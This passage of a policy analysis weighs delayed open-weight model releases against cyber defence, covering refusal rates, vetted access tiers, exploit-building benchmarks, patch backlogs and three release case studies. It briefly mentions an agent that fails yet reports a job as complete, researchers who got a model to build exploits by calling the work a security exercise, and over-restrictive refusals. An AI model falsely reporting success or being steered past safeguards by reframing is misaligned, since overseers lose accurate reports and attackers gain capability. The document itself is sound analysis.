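| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
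| GPT-5.6 Sol, system-level filters removed for vetted users | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Most defensive work doesn't involve these requests, so the 98.5% in the first row is not a refusal rate for defenders in general. The rates matter most to teams that test their own systems. Removing the external filters barely changed the result, so most of the refusals on these requests must come from the model's own training. This depends on the setting, though. On the standard version of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

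### What providers have changed

OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* (August 2026) that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". It now removes the system-level filters for approved defenders under its Daybreak Blue tier, which covers malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red gives more specialised testers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. Applicants must prove their identity and accept monitoring, and individual accounts have needed a hardware security key since September.

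OpenAI found that its permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing reports, partly because its reports were shorter. Reducing refusals is also risky, as the July attack showed. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber played no part in that attack, but warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from both misuse and the model's own behaviour.

Since Anthropic introduced its verification tiers in October, a company in Hugging Face's position has been able to get help from hosted models through Defense Access, but it has to apply in advance. Graham Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes waiting a few days for approval under the earlier version of the programme. Even the current target of two days is almost half the length of the July intrusion, and the agent took 7,677 of its actions in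 a single day.

OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access only after the attack was over. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, wrote on the website of the training company SANS, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A company approved before an incident avoids this delay, though it can still lose access later.

Verification doesn't keep the data in-house either. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, published in July, customers whose contracts barred Anthropic from storing their data had to set up a separate workspace with storage switched on before they could join. An incident responder with such a contract would therefore have had to choose between fewer refusals and the stricter data terms.

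### What a delay costs a team with a fallback

A team that has an older open model can use it whenever the hosted model refuses. Suppose a developer offers a new model over a network but withholds its weights. Let *C* be the share of the team's jobs that the new model would complete if it never refused, *O* the share that the best existing open model completes, and *r* the share of jobs that the hosted version refuses. If the hosted model refuses easy and hard jobs alike, the team completes (1 − *r*)*C* + *rO* of its jobs during the delay. With the weights, it could run the new model on everything and complete *C*. The delay therefore costs it

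*r* × (*C* − *O*)

For example, suppose the new model would complete 90% of malware jobs and the older open one 70%. If the hosted version refuses 34% of jobs, roughly the rate in Campbell's study, and the team uses the older model for those, the delay means it completes about 7 fewer jobs per 100. Without the older model to fall back on, it would complete about 31 fewer. A team that cannot use hosted models at all has an *r* of 1 and, using only the older model, completes 20 fewer.

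The share of jobs that fail can be much larger than the share of requests a model refuses. If an automated agent needs ten answers to complete an incident response and the model refuses 18.9% of requests at random, only 12% of jobs would finish without a refusal. This is a rough figure because real refusals cluster around particular subjects. A human analyst can reword a refused request or do that step by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail and still report the job as complete.

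The formula also assumes that the team has already set up the older model and has machines that can run it. If the team has to find and test a model during an attack, *O* may be close to zero for the first day or two.

The gap between *C* and *O* differs between tasks. It may be small for decoding and sorting an attacker's logs, since GLM-5.2 did this well for Hugging Face. It is larger for building exploits, where GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview in CAISI's tests. Small testing firms without vetted access have the most to lose from a delay, because hosted models refuse most of their advanced requests and the older open models are much weaker at building exploits. But organised criminals are also waiting for open models that are better at this, so a delay that hurts these firms is more likely to hold up attackers too.

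The longer a developer holds back a model's weights, the more outdated the open models available to defenders become. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2's weights back until the autumn, Hugging Face would have had to use GLM-5.1 or another older model in July, and nobody has tested whether that would have been enough. Some officials in Washington considered banning Chinese open models that month. A ban could have hindered the responders more than a delay to the next release, because it would have covered the model they were already using.

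## From finding a flaw to protecting systems

A model that answers a security team's questions hasn't protected anything yet. If it finds a flaw in the software of a hospital scanner, the scanner stays exposed until somebody has installed a fix. Turning a finding into an installed fix, or into a successful attack, takes more steps than Landolt's game included:

| Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|
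| Find the flaw | Find the flaw, or work it out from a published fix |
| Confirm that it is real and serious | Build an exploit |
| Write a fix | Find targets that still have the flaw |
| Test the fix | Deliver the exploit |
| Ship the fix | Avoid detection |
| Get it installed | |

Defenders usually divide their work among several people and organisations, while an attacker can do every step of an attack alone. A researcher may find the flaw, a volunteer may maintain the faulty component, the scanner's maker may build that component into its product, and the hospital has to install the fix.

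Models have made finding flaws much cheaper for both sides. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) examines one of Anthropic's early campaigns with Mythos Preview, in which a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. If that means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most about $400 to $800, not counting the human time needed to check it.

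Building exploits used to be much harder than finding flaws. Early in 2026 Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws with Opus 4.6 and got two crude exploits, which worked only because the testers had removed some of the browser's protections. Anthropic concluded that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. The gap helped defenders, who don't need a working exploit to fix a flaw. Mythos Preview is much better at building exploits, so defenders have lost part of that advantage.

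Models can also draft fixes and tests, but people still review each fix because it may change how a program behaves and break other software. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a person can review one such fix by hand, but a hundred are hard for anyone to understand. Shipping and installing fixes depend on release schedules, restarts and maintenance windows, which a better model does little to change. Attackers still have to find targets and deliver the exploit, though agents can now do some of that work, as they did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

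### What early access found

Firefox is the best-documented case. In a two-week trial, Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files of the browser's code. Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla accepted 22 as security flaws, 14 of them serious. Mozilla then got early access to Mythos Preview, and its Firefox 150 release fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Counting flaws from all sources, Mozilla fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

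Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the better model and better techniques for steering models, running many at once and filtering out false alarms. Mozilla built its harness on its existing testing tools and connected it to its systems for removing duplicates, assigning bugs, checking patches and preparing releases. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* warns other teams that they may have to put everything else aside to do the same. Few software makers have Mozilla's staff and tools, and most hospitals have neither.

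CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners across Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source code found another 5,500 by October. Reviewers rated more than 33,000 of the flaws high or critical. Only 33 organisations supplied data, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

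### How much of it anyone has fixed

The same October figures included more than 9,300 released patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, an Italian news report. The report doesn't identify which flaws the patches fixed. If each patch fixed one flaw, together they fixed about 7% of all the flaws. If all of those flaws were serious, the patches fixed about 28% of the serious ones. Partners may also have fixed some flaws without reporting it.

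Outsiders can follow the open-source work more closely because Anthropic publishes a ledger of those findings. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted the fixes in May. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks the ledger, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later tally from Anthropic's disclosure programme.

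| Date in 2026 | Source | Flaws counted | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Cloud Security Alliance | 1,596 reported to maintainers | 97 (6%) |
| 8 September | VulnCheck | 26,153 findings in the ledger | 202 (0.8%) |
| 2 November | VulnCheck | 37,966 findings in the ledger | 217 (0.6%) |
| Published 30 November | EconoTimes | 5,087 in 680 projects | 629 (12%) |

The percentages differ mainly because the totals count different things. The ledger listed 23,019 findings when Anthropic launched it in May, but by 22 May Anthropic had reported only 1,596 flaws to maintainers. Most findings were therefore still waiting for Anthropic to act, not maintainers. The ledger's 0.6% covers the whole process from first suspicion onwards, while the 12% is closer to a measure of what maintainers have fixed.

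The number of fixes is also uncertain. The ledger showed 217 at the start of November and the other tally showed 629 at the end, and nobody has explained the difference. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in large batches. VulnCheck found 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, so the ledger has probably fallen behind. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data looked wrong, and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check it.

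Anthropic fixed far more in its own systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues there. Those issues may have been easier to fix than flaws in widely used software. Anthropic also owns the code, can assign staff to fix it and doesn't have to persuade anyone else to install the fixes. A volunteer who maintains a popular library has none of these advantages, and the hospital can't fix the scanner's software itself.

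None of these totals measures how many systems installed the fixes. Firefox downloads its own updates and needs only a restart to install them, so Mozilla's fixes probably reached most users within weeks. A patch for the scanner might not be installed for months, until the next maintenance visit.

VulnCheck also reports that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally mean that most of these flaws were fixed before attackers noticed them. The count excludes the thousands of findings that remain secret.

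### When cheap reports cost more

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the speed of finding flaws no longer limited progress on security, and that verifying, disclosing and patching them now did. Pesoli and colleagues work out what this does to costs. They divide the cost of a campaign into generating reports (C_G), checking them (C_V), proving that a flaw matters (C_I), preparing a fix (C_R), and the maintainer's work of prioritising, reviewing and releasing it (C_T). If *N* reports come in and a share π (pi) of them are real flaws, the cost per accepted fix, leaving out C_I, is

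(C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N × π)

Better models reduce C_G, but every report needs checking, whether or not it is real, so C_V grows with *N*. If a share π of reports are real and checking each report takes *h* hours at an hourly wage of *w*, checking costs *hw*/π per real flaw. This cost doesn't depend on *N*, so sending more reports doesn't reduce it. At a given wage, only quicker checks or a larger share of real reports can lower it.

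In the Firefox trial, 22 of the 112 reports were real security flaws, so Mozilla had to check about five for each one it accepted. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, assuming each check took an expert half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. They assume $5,000 to $20,000 for the model and its tools, because Anthropic did not publish that cost. They stress that this is an exercise and not a measurement, but under these assumptions checking the reports can easily cost as much as finding the flaws.

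A volunteer maintainer usually runs out of time before money. Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a month for security and each report takes an hour to check. Getting one real flaw takes 1/π hours of checking, plus the hours needed to fix and release it:

| Reports the maintainer receives | Hours to fix and release each real flaw | Flaws fixed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 is real | 5 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 20 is real | 5 | 1.6 |
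| 19 in 20 are real | 5 | 6.6 |
| 19 in 20 are real and come with a tested patch | 2 | 13.1 |

Once the maintainer has more reports than 40 hours can cover, doubling the number of reports at the same quality produces no extra fixes. If the extra reports are worse and the maintainer can't tell them apart without checking, the number of fixes falls. A finder who checks reports before sending them and includes a good patch can triple the number of fixes. The hours are invented, but the pattern holds whenever checking takes a large part of the time.

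Some maintainers have already reached this point. In May, several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches, according to a passage of Anthropic's update reproduced at longform.social. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported by then.

Anthropic also had too few people to check its findings. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, an optional service that sends open-source projects findings nobody has reviewed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by then people had checked only about 6,000 of Anthropic's more than 29,000 candidate flaws. With the service, maintainers get findings sooner but have to check them themselves.

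Early results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, show how much work that can be. Of 34 reports, its maintainers had assessed 25, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirming six, about a quarter, as low severity. VulnCheck contrasts this with the 94.2% accuracy that Anthropic claims for its ledger, but OSS Scanner's reports skip human review, so a lower rate was likely. Maintainers who opt in also choose to take on this work, unlike those who receive large numbers of unsolicited AI-written reports.

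Pesoli and colleagues think companies that depend on open-source software should pay for checking findings and preparing fixes before they contact a maintainer. The researchers would judge programmes by the number of fixes accepted per hour of a maintainer's time, rather than the number of flaws found.

### How a published fix helps attackers

Attackers can often locate a flaw by comparing a program before and after the fix, but building an exploit from that comparison used to take specialists weeks, which gave users time to update. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 such exploits took a month or more.

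Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how quickly models can turn a published fix into an exploit. They gave several models 18 recent fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into working exploits in about 12 hours, finishing the first in under an hour. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits and Opus 4.6 produced one. The median fix reached users 19 days after it appeared in Firefox's public code, which is fast for the industry.

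Although Windows is closed source, Mythos Preview used 21 fixes to the Windows core to build eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the update.

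These tests were easier than real attacks. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser's defences, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the machine. Anthropic also switched off its models' safeguards, though those don't matter to someone using open weights.

Epoch AI then tested an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, against the whole Firefox browser. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that the model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. The model refused nothing, but the researchers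 had described the work as a security exercise.

The $1,000 figure excludes more than $100,000 that Epoch AI spent preparing and testing its set-up, so a low-skill attacker could not simply download GLM-5.3 and repeat the result. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open weights favour attack or defence overall.

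Their result means that the many fixes from programmes such as Glasswing give attackers more useful clues. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update late, but attackers can study the fix itself because the source code is public. Without a strong exploit-building model, attackers can use few of these clues. Once they have one, a hospital that updates every three months is exposed to attacks based on any fix published between updates.

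Many attacks start without any such clue. VulnCheck identified 884 flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025, and in 29% of cases the exploitation had begun by the day the flaw entered the public catalogue. Faster updates could not have helped much in those cases, but defenders had at least some time to act on the other 71%. Only about 1% of the flaws catalogued in 2025 had confirmed attacks by the end of the year, so a hospital that can tell which flaws attackers are using doesn't have to install every update at once.

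### Attempts to speed up repair

Mozilla and Google now update Firefox and Chrome every week. Mozilla used to ship its smaller updates monthly. Ament and colleagues doubt that a week is short enough when a model can build an exploit in under two days. They suggest that developers keep security fixes out of public code until the fixes are ready to ship. That is easier for a company with private code than for an open-source project whose volunteers review changes in public.

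Researchers who report flaws are also giving software makers less time to fix them. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious ones and 45 days before publishing others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, will cut its wait from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

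Anthropic's reason is that other people are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it quiet for three months no longer protects users. Its ledger gives some support for this. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 between September and November, though such a sudden jump may partly reflect a change in record-keeping. VulnCheck had predicted that others would find and fix flaws that Anthropic left waiting.

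A shorter deadline may push a flaw up a company's list of priorities, but it doesn't give a maintainer more hours to fix it. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warned that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure and promises to send a patch or another way of limiting the damage where possible. It will also agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and has given maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline. A tested patch probably helps volunteers more than a deadline does, because it reduces their work.

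### Whether repair limits make a delay more or less useful

If checking and fixing flaws are the slow steps, publishing weights earlier may do little for defence. A maintainer who can't work through the existing reports gains nothing when thousands of people get a better flaw-finding model, and may even lose time, because many of them will send unchecked reports. Attackers don't face this delay, since one working exploit is enough. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's skills can also help defenders, but on this argument attackers would benefit sooner.

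However, models can also do some of the repair work. Pesoli and colleagues consider open-weight models useful for filtering reports, drafting patches, writing tests and examining private code that a company can't send to a provider. They warn that a cheaper model which raises more false alarms may increase the total cost. But using such a model as a filter could reduce the time spent on checking, which limits maintainers. An early release would help most if the new model were much better at this work than the open models maintainers already have. By the estimates in Landolt's study, Mythos Preview improved more at building exploits than at writing patches, so its gains were a weak reason for early release.

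Slow repair also weakens the case for a long delay. If the May and November tallies count the same thing, maintainers fixed 532 of Anthropic's flaws in about six months, or roughly 85 a month. Meanwhile, the number reported but not fixed rose from about 1,500 to 4,460. At that rate, another six months of delay would bring about 500 more fixes and leave most of the flaws open. Fixing them all would take more than four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. No developer is likely to withhold weights for that long, and other laboratories would not wait. On Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 is only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills.

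This calculation treats all flaws as equally dangerous. If maintainers fix the worst flaws first, 500 fixes could remove much more than a ninth of the risk. Slow updaters could also use a delay to install existing fixes, even if maintainers fix nothing new.

Mozilla thinks defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, is more cautious and thinks the technology favours defenders provided they can patch flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Firefox nearly meets that condition, although Epoch AI could still attack it between releases. The hospital's scanner doesn't, and extra months would get it patched only if the maker used them to finish the fix and the hospital could take the scanner out of service to install it. The hospital could also use the time to move the scanner onto a separate part of its network,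 which would protect it even if the fix never came.

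## What happened when developers published weights late

Extra time helps defenders only if somebody uses it, and there are a few real delays to learn from. In three cases a developer announced a model first and published its largest weights later:

| | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 February 2019 | 16 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Largest weights published | 5 November 2019 | 27 July 2026 | 28 August 2026 |
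| Gap | 264 days | 11 days | 14 days |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Selected researchers | Anyone with an account | Anyone with an account |
| Reason given for the gap | Risk of misuse | None beyond a launch date | Extra safety evaluation |

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2, a text generator, to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Commey treats its release as the standard example of a developer using time as a policy tool. OpenAI published a small version when it announced the model, larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. It did not sell hosted access, so most people had to wait for each stage, whatever their purpose. A few university groups got the larger versions early to study how convincing the text was, how extremists might adapt the model and whether software could detect its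 output.

The delay did produce published results, including an OpenAI detector that recognised about 95% of the text from the largest GPT-2 model, though OpenAI thought this was too low to rely on alone. In November, OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't show that the delay prevented harm, because GPT-2 might have caused just as little harm if OpenAI had published all of it in February.

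Two researchers from Brown University used about $50,000 of cloud computing to train their own version of OpenAI's largest model, and published it in August 2019. Anyone could then get a comparable model about two and a half months before OpenAI published the original.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI offered hosted access to Kimi K3 from the day it announced the model. Its countdown page on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3* (2026), advertised the model's features and offered to email people when the weights came out. With less than two days left, 230 people were waiting. The page presented 27 July as a launch date and did not connect it to a safety review.

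Two outside testers, UK AISI and CAISI, used the gap to assess Kimi K3. They published their joint assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before it released the weights. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so they estimated the model's overall cyber skill from a single benchmark, with a wider margin of error than for other models. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks.

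Defenders therefore had four days' notice of what the weights could do, but no head start, because an attacker with an account could already ask the model for the same help. Moonshot had also fixed the release date before the test, so a worrying result would have mattered only if Moonshot had been willing to miss that date. It published on time (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The files came to 1.56 terabytes, so organisations without a large cluster of chips still had to wait.

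### GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Of the two Chinese developers, only Z.ai gave a safety reason for the delay. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported at launch that the weights would follow in two weeks, after additional safety evaluation. Z.ai published them on 28 August. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the company said it added the two weeks because of the model's advanced cyber skills. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) adds that Z.ai also used the time for "hardening", or making the model harder to misuse.

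Customers could use GLM-5.3 throughout the delay. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month, or $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Glasswing's prices for Mythos Preview were $25 and $125 per million. Z.ai also had a scheme for defenders, the GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program, which Axios described as tiered access for selected security partners in controlled environments. It isn't clear what these partners got that ordinary customers did not, though they may have had fewer refusals.

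The review covered only the larger model. While that model's weights were still due, the newsletter reported that Z.ai had already published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. People had been using Flash under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai admitted it was its own model. Anthropic later used Flash to build its $20 attack. If the review was meant to keep models with that kind of skill from the public for two weeks, releasing Flash undermined it.

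Z.ai published little about what the review found. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, repeats the cyber scores that the company measured itself and gave at launch. The card doesn't describe the review, the hardening, or any test of the model before and after the hardening. Evidence from users is thin and mixed. In *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, the anonymous user GrizzlyBear5678 complained that the published model was too restricted to work with, but Epoch AI got no refusals when it presented its Firefox attacks as a security exercise.

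The new licence added a requirement that companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue pass a security review before they sell GLM-5.3 as a hosted service. This could affect how large cloud firms offer the model, but not what a criminal does with a private copy.

### Z.ai's list of flaws

On launch day Z.ai opened a public site listing security flaws that, by its account, its GLM models had found. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the totals as of 18 August:

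- The site listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects.
- Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the other 2,383 secret while it notified the projects.
- It classed 1,097 as serious. Axios and noze describe these as critical or high, while My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* calls them "medium-to-high-severity". If the second description is right, fewer than 1,097 are as serious as the first suggests.

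Some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. Security teams in China joined the search, and experts reviewed the results and removed duplicates. One company, Clouditera Security, submitted 1,364 of the flaws, or 56%. Laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted another 537. noze attributes these results to a coordinated disclosure programme, not to a model. Without knowing how much the human experts contributed, nobody can tell how many flaws another group would find by running GLM-5.3 alone.

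The list shows real defensive work, but that work can't be credited to the two-week delay. The flaws were already on the site when Z.ai announced the model, so Z.ai's partners must have started earlier and had a head start of more than 14 days. Z.ai has not said how much earlier they started.

Z.ai also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code on request. That might help a small project, but someone still has to sort the results. In an earlier search by the CyberGym researchers, AI agents produced 759 crashes that led to only nine confirmed new flaws.

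### Outside reactions and checks

Greg Brockman, president of Z.ai's competitor OpenAI, objected on 17 August, three days into the gap. He linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The DeepLearning.AI newsletter suggested the alarm might be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had never gained full control of a target program in the government tests. But that result offered little reassurance about GLM-5.3, which had already scored far above Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests.

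Anthropic published its comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in September, and CAISI published its rating the same month. By early September the model's Hugging Face page showed about 410,000 downloads, which can include repeats, and 37 compressed versions made by others. Because the weights were already public, a bad result could warn defenders but could not lead Z.ai to withhold them.

### What hosted access changes

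In 2019, OpenAI's delay kept its largest model from almost everyone. Moonshot and Z.ai withheld only the weights, so attackers and security teams who were content to use a hosted model could rent it on the first day.

Only people who needed their own copy of the weights had to wait. The hospital in the earlier example may not be allowed to send patient files to a server in China, and noze pointed out on 18 August that hosted-only access ruled out any work in which code could not leave the organisation. Interpretability researchers also had to wait. Among attackers, the delay affected those who wanted to avoid being watched or to retrain the model. The hacker in the OALABS case was content with hosted models and would not have needed to wait.

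Hosted access can still favour defenders slightly if the provider uses the delay to watch for abuse and ban accounts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent attempted attacks, and Z.ai's model card mentions no misuse during the two weeks.

A short gap also helps the developer commercially, because no other company can host and sell the model until the weights are public. Commey argues that reviewers should assess a laboratory's private gains separately from any security benefit, because the gains exist whether or not defenders get a useful head start. Moonshot's 11-day gap would make sense as a sales period even if it had no safety purpose.

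### What two weeks can do

Two weeks is long enough for some tasks. A well-run company can install fixes that already exist, and browser makers now ship updates weekly. Linux distributors coordinate fixes on private mailing lists that keep a flaw secret for at most 14 days. But by the time a flaw reaches those lists, someone has found it, and often someone has written the fix.

Two weeks is probably too short to find flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed. In Landolt's game, a defender with Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks on average to ship a patch. At its baseline rates, Commey's formula for a useful head start gives defenders a 9% chance of finishing within 14 days. Z.ai's partners had started before the announcement, so their chances were probably better.

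Maintainers have also been slow to fix the flaws counted on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. If the flaws Z.ai reported were fixed at a similar pace, about 2% of the 2,383 it was still keeping secret would have been fixed during its two-week delay. The projects are different and may have worked faster, particularly on the worst flaws. Still, most of the flaws were probably unfixed when the weights came out, and anyone could then run GLM-5.3 on the same code.

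UK AISI and CAISI needed a week for a preliminary check of Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) finished its full assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the model. On that timetable, a two-week gap gives outside testers time for an early warning but not a full assessment, unless the developer gives them access before the announcement.

A developer can also finish its review in private before announcing a model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against deliberate misuse, then announced the model and published its weights on the same day. A public gap between announcement and release adds to private review only if outsiders can use that time.

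### What a developer would have to publish

Commey proposes recording four dates for every model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when the weights are published, and when each kind of user can first run it. The last is the hardest to establish, and for Kimi K3 it may come months after the weights are published. He also wants developers to write a release memorandum that names the groups affected, estimates each group's chance of getting the capability with and without the release, and gives the evidence that defenders can turn access into protection.

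For a delay like Z.ai's, outsiders would need more specific facts:

- who had the model before the weights came out, in what form and from what date;
- how many flaws those people reported, and how many maintainers had fixed by the release date;
- how well the model performed on attack tasks before and after hardening, and again after somebody had retrained it to stop refusing;
- what misuse the developer saw on its hosted service;
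- what result would have made the developer wait longer.

OpenAI published something on the first, third and fourth of these for GPT-2, though its detector and misuse studies were of little use for judging software attacks. Z.ai published a count of flaws, but its site uses "disclosed" to mean made public, so the figure of 53 disclosed flaws doesn't show how many flaws maintainers had fixed. Anthropic's dashboard gives the number of patches and the date of the count, so a developer can report this without revealing details of unfixed flaws.

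No developer in the three cases said in advance what would extend the delay. OpenAI set no date for releasing GPT-2's largest version when it announced the model, so it could respond to what it learned at each stage. Before the evaluation of GLM-5.3 was complete, Z.ai promised to release the weights in two weeks. Commey suggests naming the events that would reopen a decision, such as new foreign weights, a sharp fall in running costs, or a failure to deliver promised protections. Z.ai could have said how many of the critical flaws on its list had to be fixed before it would publish the weights.

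## Rules and isolated networks that keep institutions off hosted models

While Z.ai sold hosted access to GLM-5.3 and withheld the weights, defenders could use the model only by sending data to Z.ai's machines. Some defenders can't send their data to any provider, so they have to wait until the weights are released. A few work on networks with no outside connection. Many more work under a law, a contract or a supervisor's rules, but these usually set conditions on using hosted models and seldom ban them. Others could lawfully use a hosted model but choose not to, often because they don't want to depend on a foreign company.

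None of this slows an intruder, who can paste a hospital's stolen files into any model that will accept them.

### Networks with no way in or out

Classified work has the clearest legal restriction. American defence contractors may handle classified information only on systems the government has authorised, so an analyst can't paste a classified log into an ordinary commercial account. Agencies can still use closed models for classified work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models that American national security agencies use in classified environments while Anthropic keeps the weights private. A large government can negotiate an arrangement like this, but a regional water company probably can't.

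Water companies, power stations and factories run their machinery on industrial control networks. Operators isolate these networks mostly for safety, because an intruder or a faulty update could stop a pump or damage a turbine. Some plants use a data diode, a device that lets data travel out but not in. Such a plant can send its logs to a hosted model, and an engineer in the office can read the answer. But an AI agent that runs on the hosted model can't inspect or repair a controller inside the plant, because the diode blocks its instructions.

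On a fully air-gapped network, staff can still copy a suspicious program to a drive, carry it to a connected computer and ask a hosted model about it there. That works for one file but would be impractical for a job like Hugging Face's in July, when agents had to keep returning to the logs. Staff only have to carry open weights in once, and the model can then run inside the network indefinitely. For these defenders, a six-month delay in open weights delays the capability by close to six months, unless the provider will install a closed model on their site.

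Some utilities are stricter than they have to be. Since January 2024, the mandatory security standards for North America's power grid have let utilities store protected information about their control systems with a cloud provider, as long as the utilities control who can read it. A utility that keeps its network diagrams away from every hosted model does so by choice, though that may be sensible.

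### What four sets of rules require

HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, bars hospitals from giving identifiable patient data to a supplier without a written contract. The contract must limit what the supplier does with the data and require it to keep the data safe and report breaches. With such a contract, a hospital may use a hosted model, and HIPAA doesn't require the servers to be in the United States. The hospital should send only as much data as the task needs. If it removes the identifiers first, the rules no longer apply to the data.

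The unfamiliar program in the hospital example is probably not patient data, so the team could send it to a hosted model without a special contract. The logs are harder to share because HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers includes patients' IP addresses and device serial numbers, and logs from a patient website are full of both. A four-person team doesn't have time to remove them during an attack.

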